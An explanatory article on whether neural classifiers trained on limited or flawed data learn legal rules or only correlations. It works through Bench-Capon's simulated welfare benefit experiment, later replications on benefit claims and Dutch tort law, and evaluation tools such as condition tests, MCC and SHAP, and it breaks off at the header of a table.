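# Do neural classifiers trained on small, inconsistent or incomplete data learn a domain's rules or only correlations?

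## What it means to learn a rule rather than a correlation

A neural classifier is a program that sorts cases, such as benefit claims, X-ray scans or sentences, into categories, often just yes and no. It uses an artificial neural network, a set of connected numerical units whose settings come from training on past examples. Such a program can answer nearly every new case correctly without having learned what makes the answers correct. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law met this problem early because courts and benefits offices have to justify their decisions, and *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) tested for it with simulated benefit claims. Later studies looked for the same problem in networks trained on medical records, human preferences, logic problems and arithmetic. Poor training data make it harder to tell whether a network has learned the rules, and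 legal data in particular tend to be scarce, contradictory or incomplete.

### How a classifier learns from examples

Training starts with cases whose answers someone has already recorded. Each case is a list of facts expressed as numbers, and the recorded answer is its label. The training program feeds a few cases at a time into the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

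Most of the legal experiments use a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every node in one layer feeds every node in the next. A node multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer has a single node, whose output means yes near 1 and no near 0. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), the smallest network trained on Dutch tort law has ten inputs, one intermediate ("hidden") layer of twelve nodes and one output, for a total of 145 weights and biases. Training changes only these 145 numbers, and it does so using only the error on the labels, without any statement of the law.

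Developers normally judge a network on an ordinary test set of new cases drawn in the same way as the training data, usually a random part of the collection set aside before training. A network that has merely memorised its training cases does badly on this test, but one that has found some other way to the right answers, without learning the rule, may do very well.

### An invented rule with two conditions

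Suppose a pension fund pays a heating allowance to members who meet two conditions: they are at least 65 years old (A) and have stopped working (B). The rule is the function that gives the correct answer for every possible case in the domain, including rare ones. Here, the answer is yes if both A and B hold and no otherwise. People who still work are mostly under 65, so a case that fails B usually fails A too. A thousand past claims might look like this.

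| A: 65 or over | B: no longer working | Cases | Correct answer | Answer from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | 500 | yes | yes |
| met | not met | 20 | no | yes (wrong) |
| not met | met | 180 | no | no |
| not met | not met | 300 | no | no |

A classifier that answers yes whenever A holds, whatever the value of B, gets 980 of the 1,000 claims right. Of the 320 claims that fail B, 300 also fail A, and the classifier correctly rejects those because of age. It has learned a correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it, and so fails when the mix of cases changes. If 200 members past 65 were still at work instead of 20, and the other counts stayed the same, the classifier's accuracy would drop from 98% to 83%.

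A classifier's rationale is the basis on which it actually decides, and the rationale is sound if it matches the rule. This classifier's rationale is unsound, which its 98% accuracy does not reveal but the decisive cases do. A case is decisive for a condition when every other condition is met, so that the answer depends on that condition alone. The decisive cases for B are the 520 claims in which A holds. The classifier answers yes to all of them, which is correct for 500 and wrong for the other 20.

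The table shows how a correlation can pass for a rule, but not that networks will learn the correlation instead. In a comparably small domain, they did not. When Steging and colleagues trained networks on a rule with just two conditions, the networks scored about 98% or higher on separate tests of each condition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result in a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have separated the two classes in the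 original pictures, so no test on pictures of that kind could have shown which one the network relied on.

In the pension example, the full rule scores slightly higher than A alone because it gets all 1,000 claims right. Without the twenty awkward claims, both score 100%, and the labels provide no basis for preferring either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that score equally well on ordinary test cases. They found that networks trained identically except for the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, could behave quite differently on tests aimed at specific weaknesses. They distinguish this from cases where using the correlation raises the ordinary score. Their example is a network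 for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. More training on the same pictures would do little to fix that, because the ink helps predict the label.

### Accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the tort law domain of Steging and colleagues, the answer is no in 912 of the 1,024 possible cases, so a program that always answers no is 89% accurate.

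For this reason some of the studies report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It uses four counts: true positives (TP, correct yes answers), true negatives (TN, correct no answers), false positives (FP, yes where no was correct) and false negatives (FN, no where yes was correct). On the scale from -100 to 100,

$$\text{MCC} = 100 \times \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

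A perfect classifier scores 100, one that is always wrong scores -100, and tossing a coin scores 0 on average. The score is high only if the classifier gets most of the yes cases and most of the no cases right.

For the program that always answers no, TP and FP are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing each zero with a very small number ε. With the tort law counts, the numerator becomes 912ε − 112ε, or 800ε, which shrinks in proportion to ε. The denominator has a factor of 2ε under the root, so it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of ε. The fraction therefore goes to 0 as ε does, and the program has an MCC of 0 despite its 89% accuracy.

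MCC corrects for lopsided answers but doesn't show whether a classifier relies on a correlation. The classifier that uses only A has 500 true positives, 480 true negatives, 20 false positives and no false negatives, which gives an MCC of 96. A high MCC on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't prove that a classifier's rationale is sound either.

### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Cases that distinguish a rule from a correlation are often rare, and defects in the data can remove or corrupt them. The most obvious defect is too little data. A random sample of 50 claims from the pension fund would contain, on average, one from a member past 65 who still works, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

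Data are inconsistent when some recorded facts or labels contradict the rule or each other. A clerk may record a working member as retired when the fund rightly refused the claim, so that the fact is wrong but the label is right. The label is wrong if the fund pays someone it should have refused. In law, the standard can also change, so a court may reject a kind of complaint it upheld twenty years ago, and both judgments stay in the archive. Steging, Renooij and Verheij simulated inconsistency in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* by flipping randomly chosen facts between true and false while leaving the labels alone. They grant that flipping labels might be more realistic.

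Wrong labels are called label noise. The noise is random if the errors are independent of the case and systematic if they depend on it, and this difference can matter more than the number of errors. Ten wrong labels scattered at random over the thousand pension claims would most likely miss all twenty claims that contradict the correlation. But if the fund mistakenly paid ten of those twenty members, the full rule would disagree with those ten recorded labels, and A alone would disagree with the other ten. Both would score 99%, so errors in 1% of the claims would eliminate the rule's advantage.

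Incomplete data lack something required by the rule or for training. Whole kinds of case may be missing, for instance if members past 65 who still work never apply. Values may be missing within a case, such as a member's employment status. A multilayer perceptron needs a number for every input, so Steging and colleagues coded an unknown fact as 0.5, halfway between false and true. The true outcome may also be missing, as when a member withdraws a claim before the fund has decided it. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegien, 2025) discusses the legal version of that problem.

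### Ways of testing what a network has learned

The most direct test requires a known rule and uses a condition test set. In every case in the set, all conditions except the one being tested are met, and the facts behind that condition vary, so only a classifier that has learned it can answer every case correctly. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, where programmers check one component at a time against answers they already know. A set for testing B might contain 500 retired and 500 working members, all past 65. The classifier that uses only A would answer yes to all 1,000, giving it an accuracy of 50% and an MCC of 0.

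Someone who knows the rule can also use it to repair the training data. A tailored training set contains more decisive cases than the original, say 500 valid claims, 250 that fail only A and 250 that fail only B. A classifier that relies on A alone would get a quarter of these training labels wrong, compared with one in fifty in the original set.

Nobody can write down the full rule for ordinary language, but researchers can still test parts of it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) generated simple sentences like "I didn't love the food" and gave them to a commercial program that rates the sentiment of a text. The program failed on 76.4% of them.

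Another approach is to vary one input while holding the rest fixed. Bench-Capon took simulated claimants who met every other condition, raised their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and plotted the network's output. The plot jumps from 0 to 1 at the age limit if the network has learned it, and stays flat if age makes no difference. The same approach works for changes that should not affect the output. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in messages to airlines, the commercial program failed the test on 20.8% of the messages. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test cases from ten language datasets, mostly to reverse the correct answer. Under their strictest score, a model gets credit only if it is right on every version of a case. Performance was lower on the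 edited cases than on the originals, in some instances by as much as 25%.

A tester can know less about the rule when testing on differently sampled cases. The tester collects cases from another place, period or population and checks whether the score drops. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and used this together with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A drop in the score shows that the classifier depended on something that changed, but the tester has to investigate further to find out what.

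Researchers can also try to read a network's rationale from its weights. Bench-Capon found the raw weights of little use because they did not indicate that a claimant's sex, which affected the pension age, mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs he had added. Newer tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributes to an output. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, applied both and concluded that a network's rationale can be unsound even when its accuracy is high and the tools identify the relevant facts. The tools can show that age matters a lot without showing where the network puts the age limit or how it combines age with the other inputs.

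Gardner and colleagues write that their method has "only negative predictive power", and the same limit applies to all tests of behaviour. One wrong answer on a correctly labelled case refutes the claim that a classifier has learned the rule, but right answers support the claim only for the cases tested. In the full version of the benefit domain, for example, Steging and colleagues built their age tests from ages divisible by five. A network that granted men the benefit from 61 instead of 65 would have passed, because it gives the right answer at both 60 and 65. Tests avoid this limit only when they cover every possible case, as they can with the 1,024 cases of the tort law domain.

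## The welfare benefit experiment, where networks ignored two of six conditions

Bench-Capon wrote the rule behind his simulated benefit claims himself so that he could compare it with what a network learned, which is impossible in a poorly understood field of law where nobody knows the true rule. Lawyers call a concept open-textured when no statute settles its boundaries, as with "elderly" or "close relative". Supporters of neural networks hoped that a network could learn such a concept from past decisions without an expert analysing it first. Bench-Capon admitted that his benefit had exact conditions and looked open-textured only to someone who did not know them. He got broadly the same results in similar experiments where he blurred the sharp limits.

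### Six conditions and 64 inputs

The benefit covered pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) ranks the benefit's six conditions by how hard each should be for a network to learn, and the table lists them in that order, easiest first. The last column shows what share of claimants with random facts would pass each condition, calculated from the ranges of values in the paper.

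| Condition | Kind of test | Random claimants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is the patient's spouse | one fact that must be true | 50% |
| The claimant is not absent from the UK | one fact that must be false | 50% |
| Capital is no more than £3,000 | a limit on one number | 30% |
| The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years | a count over five facts | 18.75% |
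| The claimant has reached pension age, 60 for women and 65 for men | a limit that depends on another fact | 38% |
| The hospital is within 50 miles for an in-patient, or farther away for an out-patient | a limit whose direction depends on another fact | 50% |

A claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, when a woman qualifies and a man does not. Under the distance condition, someone visiting an in-patient thirty miles away passes and someone visiting an out-patient at that distance fails, but at seventy miles the results are reversed. Neither distance nor patient type predicts the result on its own, a pattern called "exclusive or" (XOR).

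Each claim had 64 inputs. Twelve mattered to the conditions, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones because a developer who does not understand a domain will tend to feed the network every fact on file. A program generated 2,400 training claims, half of them valid. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, each built to fail one condition, with random values for everything else. Most of these claims therefore failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon trained three multilayer perceptrons, with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new claims from the same program. The networks classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the claims correctly.

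Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions met. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, for both men and women, so they would have granted a pensioner's benefit to a child who met the other conditions. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it accepted claimants who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by fifteen years instead of five. It also scored lowest of the three on the ordinary test. When he varied the distance for in-patients and out-patients, the output of all three networks again stayed near 1.

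### Why four conditions are nearly enough

Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting. Take a network that knows only the spouse condition and assumes that claimants meet the rest. It rejects the 200 claims built to fail that condition. If half of the other 1,000 invalid claims happen to fail it too, the network rejects another 500. Each further condition lets it reject whatever is left of that condition's own group, plus half of the remaining invalid claims. His counts follow a simple formula. With *k* conditions known, the number of invalid claims that slip through is

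$$200 \times (6-k) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

A network that has learned only one condition would misclassify 500 of the 2,400 claims. The number falls to 200 with two conditions, 75 with three and 25 with four. A network that has learned four conditions would therefore get about 98.95% of the claims right, which is close to what the networks in the experiment scored.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that a random claimant has an even chance of meeting each condition. The table gives lower chances for capital and contributions, and it allows a more exact calculation, which is not in Bench-Capon's paper. Suppose a network ignores age and distance and knows the other four conditions perfectly. It can go wrong only on the 400 claims built to fail age or distance, and only when such a claim happens to meet all four of the others. The probability of that is

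$$0.1875 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.014$$

The network would make about 6 errors in 2,400 claims (400 × 0.014), not 25, and its accuracy would be nearly 99.8%.

The right figure for the 1993 data depends on how the program filled in the remaining values, and the accounts differ. Bench-Capon writes that it generated them randomly, which would favour the lower figure if his ranges were the ones published later. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, who reused the data with Bench-Capon as a co-author, write in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (2006) that the program decided at random, separately for each remaining condition, whether the claim met it. If each outcome was equally likely, 25 is correct. The lower figure fits the later versions of the data better. Steging and colleagues report an average of 4.1 failed conditions per invalid claim, which is closer to the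 figure of about 4.0 implied by the pass rates in the table than to the 3.5 that even chances would imply.

The ordinary test could hardly detect the fault on either figure, because ignoring two conditions completely would cause only 5 to 21 errors in 2,000 test claims.

### Claims that fail a single condition

Bench-Capon next tested the same networks on data in which every invalid claim failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33% for the networks with one, two and three hidden layers. He took this as support for his analysis, and it does confirm that the ordinary scores had depended on claims with several faults. But the scores are too low for the simplest version of his explanation, in which the networks ignored exactly two conditions and knew the other four perfectly. If half of the test claims were valid, as in his other data, such a network would score 83.3%,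 because it would accept all the valid claims and reject four of the six groups of invalid ones.

The networks fell 7 to 11 points short of that. Assuming they accepted every valid claim, they rejected only 45% to 53% of the invalid ones, about what they would reject if they had learned only three of the six conditions. They must have learned some of the four conditions they didn't ignore only roughly.

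The networks plausibly learned something like a points system, in which each fact in a claimant's favour raises the total, each fact against lowers it, and the network accepts the claim if the total is high enough. An invalid claim with four faults would lose enough points to fail, but a claim with one fault might keep enough to pass, even though the actual rule rejects any claim that fails even one of the six conditions. Bench-Capon did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the networks did much worse on claims with a single fault than they would have if they had only ignored two conditions.

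### Retraining on single failures

Bench-Capon then trained the networks on the kind of claim they had got wrong. The new training set again had 1,200 valid claims and six groups of 200 invalid ones, but the claims in each group failed a different condition and met the other five. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% on this set. The other two learned it, and now scored 97.91% and 98.08% on claims with single faults. Their scores on the original test barely changed, at 99.25% and 99.00%.

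The networks' rationale had improved greatly. When Bench-Capon varied the age again, the output climbed steeply from 0 to 1, and the gap between men and women was the correct five years. But the age limits were still wrong. Women qualified from 45 and men from 50, both fifteen years too early, and he gave no reason for the shift. The distance condition, which the networks had previously ignored, now affected the output in the right direction for both kinds of patient. For in-patients, the output changed at nearly the right distance, but for out-patients, the network began to accept visitors at about 40 miles instead of 50.

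A network can score 98% with a pension age that is fifteen years too low because few claims fall in the gap. If ages run evenly from 0 to 100, as in the later versions of the data, about 24% of the claims that fail only on age come from people within fifteen years of the limit. Claims that fail only on age make up a twelfth of the test, so the mistake lowers the score by about two percentage points. That is roughly all of the remaining error, although the distance limit must also have contributed.

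### Twenty times as much data

A training set of 2,400 claims with 64 inputs each is small by later standards, and the networks of 1993 were hard to train. Either could have caused the networks to ignore two conditions. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) tested both possibilities in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, which also covers Dutch tort law. They kept the three network shapes but used a modern training method. They trained on 2,400 and on 50,000 claims, using both Bench-Capon's original design and his tailored one. For each combination, they generated new data and trained a new network fifty times, then averaged the results.

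They also built two test sets of 40,000 claims each, one for the age condition and one for the distance condition, which Bench-Capon had examined only through graphs. A network that accepts every claim scores 50% on the distance set and 42.5% on the age set, because those are the shares of valid claims. The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, of the networks with one hidden layer. The last two rows are for a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions.

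| Training set | Ordinary test | Single-fault test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, 2,400 claims | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| Tailored, 2,400 claims | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| Original design, 50,000 claims | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| Tailored, 50,000 claims | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |
| Simplified, original design, 50,000 claims | 99.12 | 98.20 | 99.68 | 97.75 |
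| Simplified, tailored, 50,000 claims | 99.46 | 99.04 | 99.67 | 98.04 |

The first row reproduces the 1993 result closely, so Bench-Capon's old software did not cause it. The networks accepted nearly everyone on the distance test and about five out of six under-age claimants on the age test. An accuracy of 98.97% means about 25 errors in 2,400 claims. Ignoring two conditions explains only about 6 of those errors in these data, so the rest must come from the conditions that the networks had partly learned.

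Training on more data, 50,000 claims in the original design, raised accuracy on the ordinary test to 99.80% (about 5 errors in 2,400) and accuracy on single faults from 72% to 81%. Scores on the age and distance tests rose by about 8 and 14 points but remained low. The distance score was 64.44%, which means that the networks still accepted about 70% of the invalid claims if they accepted all the valid ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers had similar scores on the condition tests, between 64% and 67%.

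Changing the kind of claim helped far more than adding claims of the same kind. Networks trained on 2,400 tailored claims scored about 86% on both conditions, well ahead of networks trained on 50,000 claims from the original design. The pass rates suggest that the original design produced too few claims that failed on only one condition. A claim built to fail on age isolates the effect of age only if it meets the other five conditions, and in the original design the probability of that is about 0.7%. A set of 2,400 claims from that design would contain one or two that fail only on age and about one that fails only on distance. A set of 50,000 would contain about 29 and 22, respectively, while the tailored set of 2,400 has 200 of each.

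Rarity does not explain which conditions the networks missed, because claims that fail only on the spouse condition are just as rare in the original design. A claimant who is not the patient's spouse never qualifies, so this input alone predicts refusal throughout the data. Distance predicts nothing until the network combines it with the type of patient, and learning that combination hardly reduces the training error because almost every claim that fails on distance also fails another condition.

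Tailoring the small training set lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 98.97% to 96.13%, and even with 50,000 claims accuracy was slightly lower than with the original design. A developer who chose between the networks by their ordinary test scores would have picked the one with the worse rationale at both sizes. Results from the small tailored set also varied from run to run, most of all for the networks with three hidden layers, which averaged 75% on the distance test with a standard deviation of almost 13 points. With 50,000 tailored claims the variation was under one point, and the age limits appeared at 60 and 65, whereas in Bench-Capon's networks they had been fifteen years too low.

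Steging and colleagues introduced the simplified benefit because the many inputs and conditions made it hard to see what was going wrong. They removed the 52 irrelevant inputs and four of the conditions, which left four inputs. Even the original design worked well on this version. An invalid claim could now have at most two faults, and a claim built to fail on age met the distance condition half the time, so thousands of training claims had a single fault.

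The simplification changed several things at once, so it can't by itself show which of them mattered. The table also shows that networks trained on 50,000 tailored claims, with all six conditions and all 52 irrelevant inputs, still scored 97% on distance. Small networks of this kind can therefore learn the two difficult conditions among all the others if enough of the training claims depend on them.

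### Knowing which inputs matter

Both tests so far relied on someone who knew the rule. Bench-Capon had tried to build a tool that would remove that need by extracting the rationale from the network. He trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as its input and the 64 facts as its outputs, and looked at which facts moved furthest from the neutral value of 0.5 for a valid claim. The spouse fact moved furthest, to 0.995. Absence, capital, age and the five contributions also stood out, but two irrelevant facts ranked above sex. Distance (0.56) and type of patient (0.409) stayed near 0.5. He expected this, because the method measures each fact separately, and valid claims include both types of patient and all distances, though only in certain combinations.

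Steging and colleagues repeated the attempt with SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide a network's output for one case among the inputs. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a weighted sum to the network's responses. The researchers applied both tools to networks trained on each of the four sets of six-condition claims, using 500 test claims from the original design. They averaged the SHAP values over all 500 claims and checked that 120 separate LIME explanations did not contradict these averages.

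Someone who knew which inputs should matter could use SHAP to see that something was wrong with the networks trained on 2,400 claims in the original design. Most of the relevant inputs stood out from the irrelevant ones, but sex and type of patient were missing from the top twenty, and distance had no more influence than the irrelevant inputs.

Age was not among the exceptions, although the same networks did badly on the age test. This is consistent with their having learned a points system. Age can strongly affect the total, and so have a high SHAP value, even if a low age is never enough to refuse a claimant who meets all the other conditions.

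The tools failed more seriously on the networks trained on 50,000 claims in the original design. SHAP now rated type of patient and distance as highly influential and the irrelevant inputs as unimportant. Of the relevant inputs, only sex scored low, and it matters for very few claimants. These ratings made the networks' rationale look sound, even though the condition tests had shown that it was not, with scores of 60% on age and 64% on distance.

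With an XOR condition, an input can be important to a network and still be misused. A network with the distance condition reversed would accept people visiting in-patients more than 50 miles away and out-patients less than 50 miles away. In a population with equal numbers of in-patients and out-patients at every distance, each input would have the same average influence in this network as in one with the correct condition, because both depend on the same facts to the same degree. Average influence can reveal that a network neglects a relevant input, as it did with the small training set, but it cannot distinguish these two networks.

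### Learning from explained decisions

Možina and colleagues tried the same problem with CN2, an established program that learns rules of the form "if these facts hold, then refuse". Such rules should be easier to check than a neural network because they are written out in words. They trained CN2 on 70% of a set of 2,400 claims. Bench-Capon knew the actual rule behind the claims, but his co-authors who ran CN2 did not.

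CN2 produced six rules, which classified 99% of the claims correctly in both training and testing. Five were correct or nearly correct. They refused claimants with capital above £2,900, aged 59 or under, absent from the UK, not married to the patient, or without contributions in two particular years. The sixth refused anyone over 89, a condition the benefit doesn't have. CN2 missed the distance condition and nine of the ten pairs of unpaid contributions that should each lead to refusal.

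The gap between accuracy and rationale therefore also occurs in methods other than neural networks, but which conditions go missing depends on the method. Možina and colleagues point out that a neural network can easily represent "at least four of five" because it already computes weighted sums, whereas a program that writes separate rules needs ten of them. Another rule-learning program, HeRo, left out the contributions condition on the same data. All three methods had trouble with the distance condition.

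Možina and colleagues then let an expert explain individual decisions. Their method repeatedly splits the training claims, learns rules from one part, and finds the claim that those rules most often get wrong. The expert explains that claim's outcome, for example by saying that the patient was an in-patient and the distance was too great. The program must then find a rule that covers the claim and includes the expert's reasons among its conditions, before it looks for the next problematic claim.

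Seven explained claims were enough to bring accuracy to 99.8%, with one error in 720 test claims. Two rules for distance replaced the baseless rule about people over 89. They put the limit at 735, although it was 750 in this version of the data. Four more rules covered some of the missing combinations of contributions. The error was on the claim of an 84-year-old man who had missed two contributions in a combination that none of the rules included.

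This method requires much less work from the expert than Bench-Capon's tailored training set, because the expert explains seven decisions instead of stating the full rule in advance. Courts and benefits offices usually record some reason for each decision, so the explanations may already exist. But the search for troublesome claims stops when the rules make no more errors on the training data, and a condition can still be missing. The final rules omit sex because every man between 60 and 65 in the data also failed some other condition. No claim depended on the higher pension age for men, so leaving it out caused no errors that would have led to a question for the expert.

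The researchers also tested both versions of the program with random label noise, because by one estimate officials may decide 20% or more of such cases wrongly. In the noisiest tests, they replaced 20% and 40% of the training labels with random answers, about half of which would be correct by chance. At 20%, accuracy on clean test claims fell to 88.7% for CN2 and 92.0% for the version with explanations. At 40%, the scores were 83.3% and 85.0%. The explanations contained no errors, and they improved accuracy at every noise level but recovered only part of the loss.

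### What real claimants would look like

These results depend on how the invalid claims came about, a problem Bench-Capon raised himself. People are unlikely to claim a benefit unless they have some chance of getting it. Real invalid claims might therefore fail only one or two conditions, and only narrowly, so a benefit office's files would resemble his tailored training set more than his original one. A network trained on such files might acquire a reasonable rationale without any tailoring. He called this argument plausible but not conclusive, since it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

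Steging and colleagues disagree and call the original design more realistic because the researcher controls so little of it, but that is a weak reason. In the original design, most invalid claimants have a random age from 0 to 100, so many are children, and more than 80% of random claimants fail the contributions condition. Bench-Capon has the better argument on this point, because no pensions office receives claims like that.

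His argument does not apply to every condition, however, because claimants screen themselves according to the rules they know. If everybody knows the pension age and hardly anyone understands the contribution rules, many claims in the files will fail on contributions and almost none on age. A network trained on them would gain little accuracy by learning the age condition, and an ordinary test on similar claims would not reveal the gap. The mistakes would start when the claimants changed, for instance if a new online form led younger people to apply. None of these studies used real benefit claims, so it is not known how often a real claim fails on only one condition, and a developer who does not already know the conditions cannot work this out from the files.

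## Dutch tort law learned from a third of the possible cases

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* also covers part of Dutch tort law, the law on when someone who causes damage has to pay for it. Each case consists of ten yes-or-no facts, so a training set could hold all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. No training set could do that for the welfare benefit, where age, capital and distance alone allow about 100 million combinations. Steging and colleagues computed every tort label from the rule, so no label is wrong, and no fact is unknown. The only defect in the smaller of their two training sets is that it leaves out about two thirds of the possible cases.

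### The duty to repair damage

Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, turned the two articles of the Dutch civil code that govern this duty into logical rules. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the version in the experiment is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{duty} &= \text{damage} \land \text{causation} \land \text{imputable} \land \text{unlawful} \land \text{purpose met}\\
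\text{imputable} &= \text{fault} \lor \text{law} \lor \text{common opinion}\\
\text{unlawful} &= \text{unwritten norm} \lor \big((\text{right} \lor \text{statute}) \land \lnot\,\text{justified}\big)\\
\text{purpose met} &= \lnot\,\text{statute} \lor \text{protective purpose}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two conditions are one fact each: someone suffered damage, and the act caused it.

An act is imputable to the person who committed it on any of three grounds. The usual one is fault, as when a driver parks badly and dents another car. The second is the law, which can make people responsible without fault, for instance for some acts that result from a disability. The third is common opinion. In Verheij's example, a driver swerved to avoid a deer and hit an oncoming car, and the Dutch Supreme Court held the driver liable even though it did not consider the driver at fault.

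An act is unlawful if it violates someone's right, a statutory duty or an unwritten norm of proper social conduct. A justification, such as a police officer's order, excuses the first two kinds of violation but not the third, because Dutch legal doctrine often assumes that a breach of proper social conduct cannot be justified.

The last condition is an exception for statutes that were not meant to protect against the claimant's loss. A dentist who loses income to an unlicensed competitor cannot recover the loss on the ground that the competitor had no licence, because licensing rules exist to protect patients. Breaking a statute can therefore both establish a claim and defeat it, so the last two conditions depend partly on the same fact.

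The formula simplifies the law. In *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Zheng and Verheij discuss a 1958 case in which a military aircraft damaged a power line and a textile factory lost its electricity. The duty the State had broken was not meant to protect the factory, but the court still ordered compensation because the State had also broken an unwritten norm by creating a dangerous situation. Under the formula, the State would have no duty to compensate the factory, because the purpose exception overrides everything else. Twenty-eight of the 1,024 cases combine these features, so the labels the networks had to learn follow the formula but not always the decisions of Dutch courts.

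### Two conditions with swapped names

The 2021 paper and *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, by Steging and colleagues, evidently swap the names of the second and third conditions. Both call the second condition unlawfulness, although it requires fault, law or common opinion, and the third imputability, although it concerns rights, statutes and unwritten norms. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* also quotes the article itself, under which fault, law and common opinion are the grounds for imputing an act. Steging (2022) calls the second condition imputability in *Responsible AI*, a set of seminar slides.

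The sizes of the condition test sets show that the swap does not extend to the results, where it would matter a great deal. Each set contains every case in which all the other conditions are met. For imputability in the legal sense, the other facts can meet their conditions in 16 ways, and the three grounds can take 8 combinations, of which 7 make the act imputable, giving 128 cases, 112 of them positive. For unlawfulness, the three grounds can meet the imputability condition in 7 ways, and the remaining facts have 24 combinations that satisfy the purpose exception, of which 16 are unlawful, giving 168 cases, again with 112 positive. The 2021 paper lists these sizes and proportions for its "Imputability" and "Unlawfulness" sets, so the column headings in its results can be read in their legal sense.

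### Results with 5,000 and 500 training cases

Both training sets are half positive and half negative, although only 112 of the 1,024 possible cases are positive. The set of 5,000 contains every possible case, most of them several times. The set of 500 contains 35.35% of the possible cases. Steging and colleagues used the same three network shapes as for the welfare benefit and again averaged fifty runs. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. Its last row, which is not in the paper, shows the score of a program that always finds a duty.

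| Training cases | Hidden layers | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness test | Imputability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 99.86 | 99.76 | 99.67 | 99.50 |
| 500 | 1 | 98.45 | 97.24 | 92.80 | 91.22 |
| 500 | 2 | 99.03 | 98.27 | 95.71 | 94.38 |
| 500 | 3 | 98.23 | 96.83 | 92.96 | 91.45 |
| Always yes | – | 50.00 | 10.94 | 66.67 | 87.50 |

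The runs with 5,000 cases show that these networks can represent the whole rule, including its exceptions, and that the training method can find it. The networks' size therefore does not explain what went wrong with 500 cases.

With 500 cases the ordinary score fell by less than two points. The scores on the condition tests look respectable too, but on the imputability test the networks scored only 4 to 7 points higher than a program that always answers yes (last row), compared with 26 to 29 points higher on the unlawfulness test. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

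### Counting the cases that could teach imputability

The papers do not explain why imputability suffered most. The following explanation relies on a count of the relevant cases, derived from the formula, and on inferences from the published scores.

A coverage of 35.35% is 362 of the 1,024 cases, exactly the number of distinct cases in a training set with all 112 positive cases and 250 different negative ones. Such a set would also fit Steging and colleagues' description of their sampling, in which each possible case is represented equally within its half of the data. The 250 positive places would then hold each positive case two or three times, while 662 of the 912 negative cases would be missing. If so, there was no duty to pay in any of the cases the networks had not seen.

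The scores support this reading, since they imply that the networks erred almost only by finding a duty where there was none. An accuracy of 97.24% on all 1,024 cases means about 28 errors. If all 28 are negative cases that the network wrongly accepted, its accuracy on a balanced test should be 98.45%, which is the reported ordinary score. The same calculation matches the other two networks' scores to within 0.01 percentage points. A wrongly rejected positive case would lower the balanced score about eight times as much as a wrongly accepted negative one, so the networks can have wrongly rejected hardly any positive cases.

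As with the welfare benefit, the best evidence for a condition comes from negative cases that meet all the other conditions. The next table shows how many cases fail exactly one condition and how many of these 250 randomly chosen negative cases would include on average. The last column converts the condition test scores of the networks with one hidden layer into numbers of cases, assuming the networks accepted every positive case.

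| Condition | Cases that fail only this condition | Expected in training | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
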